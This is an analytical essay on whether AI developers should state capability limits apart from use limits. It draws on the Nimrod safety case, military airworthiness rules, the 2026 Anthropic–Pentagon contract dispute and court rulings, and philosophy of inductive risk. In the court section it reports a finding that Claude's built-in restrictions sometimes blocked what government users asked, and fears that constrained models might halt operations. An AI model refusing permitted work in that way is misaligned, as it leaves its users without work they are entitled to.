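Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling, or else leaked from a coupling, and then reached a very hot air duct in a compartment near the wing. The danger had built up over decades. The original design included a duct for hot air from the engines, and engineers added another hot-air system around 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air about ten years later. Checking such modifications is the job of airworthiness engineers.

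The Nimrod also had a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 under a contract with the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser and was meant to check the work before the ministry's Nimrod project team approved it.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ had approved the work without properly checking the reports, and the project team had handed much of the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The safety case rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable, even though fuel leaks were a familiar problem on the aircraft.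 People assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, so they treated the analysis as paperwork to get through.

The review also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had weakened airworthiness engineering within the ministry. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but on top of the budget by 2004. The engineers kept their titles and procedures but no longer had enough influence, or in some cases enough curiosity, to stop a weak argument.

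Britain kept the Nimrod's technical limits separate from its decisions about missions, but this did not prevent the crash because the technical assessment was wrong. A commander who sends an aircraft out after reading that a fire is improbable has accepted only the risk stated in the document, not the real risk. A customer who relies on a developer's error rate is in the same position, and a neat table of capability limits could make things worse by making a careless estimate look like a measurement.

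On Haddon-Cave's advice, Britain set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. Under its rules, each type of military aircraft needs a *Release to Service*, the document that permits service flying within stated limits. The team responsible for the type's airworthiness recommends its contents, and a separate authority within the service issues it. Senior commanders called duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life in the flying they control.

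British rules have also provided for a "clearance with limited evidence" and an "operational emergency clearance". A commander may use the emergency clearance only when an urgent operational need could justify more risk than usual. An AI developer or customer could use both labels. A model with three weeks of testing would carry the limited-evidence clearance, and a commander who used a model outside its tested range to save lives would need the emergency clearance.

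### Who could ground a military AI system?

The US armed forces already use general-purpose AI models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US commanders in the war with Iran used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Directive 3000.09 would probably not require a senior review of such a model, because the directive covers only weapon systems and the model ranks targets without firing at them, although a bad ranking can still get the wrong people killed.

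In January 2026 the Pentagon published an *AI Acceleration Strategy*, which set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they come from a statute. The strategy also requires the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, but leaves the details to later guidance. It calls for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. The department is therefore loosening developers' use limits while gaining the power to skip tests that would reveal capability limits.

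The case for moving fast is serious. Models improve so quickly that a two-year certification would give soldiers a model several generations old. If a new model misidentifies fewer targets than the one it replaces, each month of delay also harms people, although no accident report will list them. The strategy itself argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. They also think that a single test before a long deployment is obsolete for models that change constantly, and that military advantage depends on how widely a force adopts a technology.

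Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the capacity to evaluate the models it now admits. It went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight in May 2026, with no matching increase in testing staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum signed in June made assurance, meaning confidence that systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also expect rapid adoption to be self-defeating, because operators who do not know how a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it.

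They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old and current ones may do much better, so the figures are weak evidence about what the Pentagon uses today. The wide range is more useful because it suggests that a commander needs results for the particular model and task, which a rushed evaluation is least likely to provide.

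The board's power to waive a test differs from risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E. An official who accepts the risk of the cracked bracket knows what might happen, roughly how likely it is and which limit reduces it, whereas one who waives the test may never learn that the bracket cracks. Some waivers are harmless, for instance when another service has already run the same test. In other cases, knowing who signed the waiver does little to make up for the missing result.

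Several Pentagon offices do part of an airworthiness authority's job. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the autonomous weapons that office oversees have met testing standards. The director approves some of the test plans, but other officials approve the weapons themselves. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the department was cutting the testing office and ending its public reports. The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, and critics warned of costly mistakes.

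Another office has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people cannot examine every new version of eight suppliers' models. The Nimrod's engineers at least had a recognised authority, and an investigator could trace its decline. But nobody in the Pentagon appears to have the combination of independence, engineering staff and power to withhold approval for AI that NAVAIR has for aircraft.

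The Navy's treatment of software suggests a compromise between the 30-day rule and a full certification for each model. Changes to flight-control software need a new clearance. For some other software, NAVAIR can issue a "green box" clearance, which lets a team install new versions without seeking approval for each one. It decides case by case, mainly for test flights, when the software does not connect to the aircraft's primary systems or cannot affect its airworthiness. An AI authority could similarly let units replace the model that drafts their supply reports within a day of release, but require new tests before they replace the one that ranks targets. The authority would have to track where each model's output goes, because a supply report can end up in a targeting file.

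Congress could prevent the board from waiving some of these tests by writing them into law. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the defence bill for 2027. The bill would also need to pay for engineers, because a statutory test could still become a formality if the office running it had three employees.

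## The case for leaving permitted use to law and the customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Navy's engineers set the limits on an aircraft and its commanders choose the missions, but both work for the same government. Anthropic, a private supplier, also wanted a say over missions. It sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon refused to keep buying AI on such terms. It held that a developer may report what its model does badly but may not forbid a lawful use.

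### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using versions made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides disputed little of it. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

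For about two years, these bans caused no recorded trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March.

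On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Secretary of Defense), made the demand general policy. His AI strategy requires an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. This term lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, and the developer can't add its own prohibitions.

The two sides also clashed over a particular operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) links the episode to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Judge Lin noted that it was unclear from the government's file whether the executive doubted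 that Claude could do the task, objected to it on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

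Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed formal determinations under two separate statutes on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that the two sides were "very close".

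### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon answers to an elected president and must follow the laws Congress writes, while Amodei answers to nobody the public elected. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful military use on principle, another supplier could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or change its principles when it changes owners. People who like Anthropic's two bans might well dislike another company's. On this view, anyone who thinks the armed forces should not run mass surveillance should persuade Congress to outlaw it.

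In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei concedes that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic has never objected to particular operations. But he defends two standing exceptions and says that, as far as the company knew, they had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

The Pentagon also has a practical objection: nobody can draft standing exceptions well enough in advance. Suppose a contract bans fully autonomous weapons and a hundred drones attack a ship at once. An officer can approve the first few shots but not all of them, and so switches on a system that picks its own targets among the drones. The crew has perhaps a minute to decide whether a human is still "in the loop", which lawyers could argue about for weeks. The parties could add an exception for drones, but next year's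 threat might require another. Even the wording of this ban varied, from "lethal autonomous warfare" in the policy to "fully autonomous weapons" in Amodei's statement.

In a declaration to the court, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If his account is right, the arrangement was unworkable, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Her finding weakens Michael's charge that the company wanted an "approval role", but it doesn't solve the problem of how to draft a ban that works in an emergency. A ban with no exceptions would be even less workable than one that required a phone call.

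A weakness of "any lawful use" is that it protects people only as well as the law does. Amodei points out, for example, that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people. The Pentagon can reply that Congress should fix this. That is a good answer about who should decide, but Congress may take years, and agencies could do a lot of surveillance in the meantime.

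The Pentagon's view of who should decide permitted use also doesn't justify everything it did to Anthropic. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. One can agree with him about who should make military decisions and still think he had no right to do that.

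### Why Anthropic banned the two uses

In his statement, Amodei defends the surveillance ban on principle. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and says that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. He defends the ban on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He thinks such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but says that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

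The surveillance ban is clearly a use limit under the four questions from the first section (what evidence would lift the limit, who may lift it, whether it lapses when the model improves, and what follows if someone crosses it). No accuracy score would lift the ban. A model that assembled people's records without error would worry Amodei more, since he objects to what the government could do with the result. If Congress stopped agencies from buying such records, "any lawful use" would no longer cover the purchases, and much of the ban might become unnecessary. Until then, only Anthropic could give permission, and a customer that went ahead without it would break its contract however well Claude performed.

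The weapons ban has features of both a capability limit and a use limit. Better evidence of reliability would remove the main objection, and Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability but that the Pentagon did not accept. However, his statement names no test the model would have to pass. He also asks for oversight and "proper guardrails", which a more accurate model would not provide. Even if the Pentagon's own testers had decided that Claude was good enough, the ban would still have applied until Anthropic agreed to lift it. The ban was therefore a use limit that Anthropic justified mostly with a claim about capability, like the earlier rule on drug doses.

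On 15 January, however, Amodei wrote in an email to Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any wish to second-guess the department. He also gave a technical reason for the surveillance ban, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Researchers could test this, for example by giving Claude 1,000 requests about foreign suspects and counting how often it returned records on Americans that nobody had asked for. A count of zero would address the concern in the email but not the one in the public statement, because the test doesn't cover an agency that spies on Americans deliberately.

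In the court case, Anthropic argued that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. It also described its usage policy as covering applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", which sounds like a statement about the product.

These reasons are compatible. An engineer who refuses to sign off a cracked bracket can believe both that it will break and that signing would be wrong. But a Pentagon official who read all the reasons could fairly wonder whether any test result would have ended the bans. Good results might have ended the ban on autonomous weapons but almost certainly not the one on surveillance, and Anthropic negotiated over both together.

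### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

A company that builds patrol aircraft does not tell the Navy which coast to patrol, and missile manufacturers do not approve targets. By that standard, Anthropic asked for something unusual. Aircraft manufacturers publish many limits, but their contracts do not normally forbid a type of mission.

The comparison with an aircraft manufacturer helps Anthropic in one respect. A manufacturer can warn that a wing may fail above a certain load without being accused of seizing a veto over the aircraft's use. If Anthropic's engineers believe that Claude would pick the wrong targets, they should say so, and the Pentagon has good reason to listen. Its own directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing.

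The armed forces can use equipment despite a manufacturer's warning. In the Navy, the technical authority makes its own finding, and a senior official may then accept a known risk. If the Pentagon handled the weapons ban this way, Anthropic would hand over its evidence about targeting errors and a named official would decide whether to go ahead, a decision that Anthropic's contract left to Anthropic.

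According to the district court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it. They use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so the customer may know more than the developer about how well Claude does military work, which is a reason to let the customer decide. This argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because prompts can imitate a request for an intelligence summary much more easily than a battle against an enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

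An armed force usually orders a combat aircraft for known roles and agrees with the manufacturer beforehand on what the aircraft must withstand, whereas Anthropic trained Claude for general use and its customers keep finding new roles for it. A tractor manufacturer that learned of a plan to mount missiles on its tractors could reasonably object that it never designed them for that use.

A manufacturer that does not want to sell missiles can choose not to make them. Anthropic does not have this option, because the model that summarises reports might also be able to choose targets. If it wants to supply the first service and not the second, it has to say so in its terms. The weapons ban therefore resembles a decision not to enter a line of business, which companies routinely make without anyone calling it a veto. The Pentagon's best reply is that the resemblance ends at the sale. A company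 that makes only radar can stay out of missiles, but once the Navy owns the radar, the company cannot forbid the Navy from connecting it to a missile launcher.

Aircraft also change little from year to year, apart from modifications the customer approves. But the Pentagon would want each new version of Claude, and Anthropic trains every one. This dependence on Anthropic mattered in court.

### Two statutes and two rulings

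Hegseth had relied on two laws, one of which allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
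| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same first two acts, "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it notice and a hearing beforehand. She also found that the designation violated section 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, and not open disagreement about contract terms. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

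She gave several reasons for doubting that the Pentagon really feared sabotage. In the memorandum that was the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". In the same months, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, in sensitive work.

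Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his powers. She ruled for several agencies on some claims because they had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

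Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that nearby words such as "sabotage" show that Congress had hostile acts in mind. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the neutral definitions that the majority adopted instead. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow", so a supplier with good motives can do both. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

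Anthropic lacks access to installed models, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

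Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it and concluded that it requires subversive acts carried out by deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor meets the definition if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

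Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reliance on a dictionary, arguing that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a list that begins with sabotage. But the majority has a textual point, since the 2018 Act refers to "any person" where the older statute refers to "an adversary".

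The two courts disagree less about the statutes than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. They do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. According to the majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted against the company only when he refused the contract term.

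Lin relied on the government's own explanation. Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. That would be a strange reason to include if only the contract mattered. Both courts may be partly right. The refusal probably set off the response, and the publicity probably made it harsher. This would also explain why Michael was still close to a deal on 4 March.

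The majority's reading makes it hard to keep capability limits and use limits apart, because the two differ in the reason behind them and the majority held that reasons don't matter under the 2018 Act. A supplier that prohibits autonomous weapons in its contract because the model makes too many mistakes is declining to allow a use, just as it would be if it prohibited them on principle. Publishing an error rate does not count as declining. A supplier that wants to comply with the ruling therefore has reason to publish warnings and avoid prohibitions, even where it doubts that the customer will heed a warning.

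Some of the judges' worries were about the model's capability and had little to do with Anthropic's rules. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These doubts apply to every large model, and in the California case the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's.

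### The appeals and the rival suppliers

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but they show that such reversals happen.

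In April the government had appealed Lin's first order in the California case, a preliminary injunction from March. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. Anthropic's victory in California removed one label and the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

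Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A few days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. This is close to the Pentagon's position. But OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so he may not have been impartial. Neither remark shows which uses OpenAI's contract forbids, if any.

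Hegseth's strategy requires the "any lawful use" term in every new AI contract, so the suppliers that have since joined the Pentagon's classified networks have presumably accepted it in some form. Not all of their staff agree with the policy, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Would separate documents have changed the outcome?

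Some of the quarrel might have been avoided if, in December 2025, Anthropic had given Michael one document reporting how often Claude misidentified targets in various conditions and another listing the uses Anthropic would not allow and why. Michael would have known which test results could end the objection to autonomous weapons, and the two sides could have discussed how to get them. The executive's question about the operation abroad might also have done less damage. The people planning the operation could have used a doubt about Claude's performance, while a moral objection would have been a matter for the contract negotiators. Michael did not find out which it was and took the question as a sign that the software might stop working.

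But the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions, whatever the reasons for them. Hegseth found the company's concerns understandable but would not let a supplier hold a veto. Moving the bans into a separate document would have made that veto more visible but left it in place.

To satisfy him, Anthropic would have had to turn the weapons ban into a warning and drop the surveillance ban. It could conceivably have replaced the weapons ban by publishing its evidence and leaving the decision to the Pentagon's review. Amodei's statement suggests he would have refused, because he says Anthropic "will not knowingly provide a product" that endangers soldiers and civilians. A supplier that expects people to die if the customer ignores its warning may reasonably feel that a warning isn't enough. Dropping the surveillance ban would have been harder, because a warning that Claude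 sometimes collects too much data would not address Amodei's main objection, which is to surveillance that works.

Both courts' accounts of the motive support the same answer. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal caused the designation, the existence of the second document would have been enough to cause it. If Lin is right, even accepting the terms on 27 February might not have helped Anthropic. She took the government's filings as a concession that this alone would not have prevented the punishment, since the Pentagon said it would still have feared secret changes to the model.

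Neither ruling depended on how often Claude would choose a wrong target. The emails and declarations are good evidence of what Anthropic believed about its model and what it told the Pentagon, but showing that Anthropic was right would require testing Claude in conditions close to those of battle.

Such tests matter more under "any lawful use" than they did under Anthropic's contract. That contract barred the Pentagon from letting Claude choose and attack targets on its own, whether or not anyone had measured its errors. Where a supplier has accepted the new term, a commander may let its model do this if the law and the department's own rules permit it, and will need to know how often the model makes mistakes.

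## The case against separation: "reliable enough" is a value judgement

Suppose testers tell a commander that a model picks the wrong target once in 500 attempts. The commander still has to decide whether that is good enough, and more testing will not settle it. Every capability limit requires a similar judgement, because it is a claim that a system does not perform a task reliably *enough*. Critics of separation conclude that a developer cannot move all its value judgements into a list of permitted uses, since it needs some of them to interpret the test results. Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1950s, using vaccines and ball bearings as examples.

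### Rudner and the cost of a mistake

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumes that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, while a factory inspector can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

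Rudner argued that the scientific method itself involves value judgements. A statistician who tests at the 5% level, for example, accepts being wrong one time in twenty, and Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their feelings into the laboratory, but Rudner thought this proved little, because a defender of neutral science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good scientists keep their feelings out of it.

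Simple arithmetic shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit B each time it succeeds and a loss L each time it fails, and that it fails in a fraction p of cases. The average result of using it is then (1 − p)B − pL. If the alternative is to do nothing, using the system is worthwhile when this is above zero, which works out as:

p < B / (B + L)

A courier firm might save €1 whenever a model correctly translates a delivery note and lose €99 whenever a mistake sends a parcel astray. With B = 1 and L = 99, the firm can tolerate a failure rate of up to 1%. A clinic might also save €1 on each correctly translated dosage leaflet but put the harm from a wrong one at €9,999, so its threshold is 0.01%. A model that fails 0.5% of the time in both jobs is reliable enough for the courier, which gains an average of 50 cents per note. The clinic would lose an average of €49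 per leaflet, because that failure rate is fifty times its threshold.

The clinic's €9,999 is also a judgement about what a patient's suffering is worth, and a patient might choose a much larger number. The threshold changes again with the quality of the alternative. If the courier already employs a translator who fails 0.4% of the time at no extra cost, the model's 0.5% is no longer good enough. The army has a city to evacuate and only four interpreters, so it can accept a higher failure rate.

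### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable they are, so that other people can act on them.

Jeffrey imagines a laboratory that has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child from the batch, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard does not help, because the veterinarian would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey would instead give both the same probability that the batch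 is free of active virus. He also allows that the scientist could take on the second job of making a separate decision for each.

Jeffrey works through a smaller decision in numbers. A skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as falling in is bad, the calculation is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, and the skater should go. If the water is cold enough to make falling in five times as bad, the calculation becomes 4 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −1, and the skater should not go, even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

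A developer could follow this advice by publishing its translation model's failure rate and test conditions instead of calling the model "reliable". Each customer would then supply its own B and L. In the US Navy, engineers similarly estimate the chance of losing a camera pod, and an official decides whether to accept that risk. The developer would have no reason to write "not for medical use" on the grounds that 0.5% is too high, since the courier and the clinic could each work out whether it is too high for them.

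Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so reporting it still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it, though they would not save Rudner's. He also conceded that science does not much resemble his account of it. Physics textbooks, for instance, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

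The difficulty is smaller for a developer than for a philosopher. If checkers find 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 sentences, the developer can publish those two numbers without anyone having to accept that the true rate is exactly 2%. A reader can then calculate that the rate probably lies between about 1.3% and 3.1% at the customary 95% level, or choose a stricter level and get a wider range.

But customers often want a simpler answer. A hospital manager comparing forty products may ask only whether each one is "suitable", "suitable with caution" or "unsuitable", and somebody then has to decide which label a 2% figure gets. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that for practical reasons they cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate their results. A developer can reduce the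 problem by printing the figure next to the label.

### Douglas: values enter before anyone calculates p

Jeffrey's solution assumes that scientists can estimate the probability without weighing the consequences of error. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often cannot. She uses the philosopher Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel considered this risk at the end of an investigation, but Douglas argues that it also arises earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify what they see and interpret the results.

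Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists later examined the same slides from the female rats twice more, and the journal version of Douglas's paper sets out how many rats with liver tumours each evaluation found:

| Daily dose per kg of body weight | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, for the paper industry |
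|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose of dioxin, 40%, 54% or 18% of the rats were judged to have tumours, depending on who examined the slides. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may burden industry with needless rules, while counting none makes it look safer, which may expose the public to more of it. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the two higher doses had also caused liver damage, so an expert could recognise them through the microscope.

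The table does not prove that anybody's values changed the count. The 1990 team used a newer classification system, and experts can disagree about a slide without thinking about regulation. All three evaluations found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the untreated rats, so the different counts did not overturn the finding that those doses were harmful. But Douglas's point is about what the pathologists ought to do. They had to put the doubtful slides in one group or the other and could foresee who would suffer from a mistake, and she thinks ignoring those consequences would have been irresponsible.

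Interpreting the counts raised the same problem. Scientists disagreed about whether dioxin has a dose below which it causes no cancer. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the untreated rats, but with only 50 rats per group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

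Douglas limits her claim in two ways. Scientists need not consider the consequences of a mistake if it is extremely unlikely or would affect nobody outside their field. Values also never count as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

The developer of the translation model also has to decide how to classify doubtful cases. Suppose its checkers review 1,000 sentences and find 14 that are clearly dangerous and 12 that are borderline, such as "take with food" for "take after food". The failure rate is 1.4% if they count only the clear mistakes and 2.6% if they also count the borderline ones. A hospital whose contract allows only languages with an error rate below 2% could use the model in the first case but not in the second. The checkers' choice of what to count therefore decides whether the hospital can use the model, even though they might say they only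 counted mistakes.

The choice of speakers matters just as much. Suppose another 1,000 sentences include 900 from people in the capital, with a 1% failure rate, and 100 from people in a rural region, with an 11% failure rate. That makes 9 + 11 = 20 failures, so the developer can truthfully report a 2% failure rate, but a clinic in the rural region would see a rate more than five times as high. If the developer had tested nobody from the region, the published figure would have been 1%, and the clinic could not have corrected it by choosing B and L carefully.

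Jeffrey's advice therefore works if the developer publishes not only p and the test conditions but also its rule for counting failures, the results for borderline cases and a breakdown by group. The clinic could then recount the failures itself. It still could not recover what the developer never recorded, and the developer has to decide what to record before it knows who its customers will be.

### Objecting to failure and objecting to success

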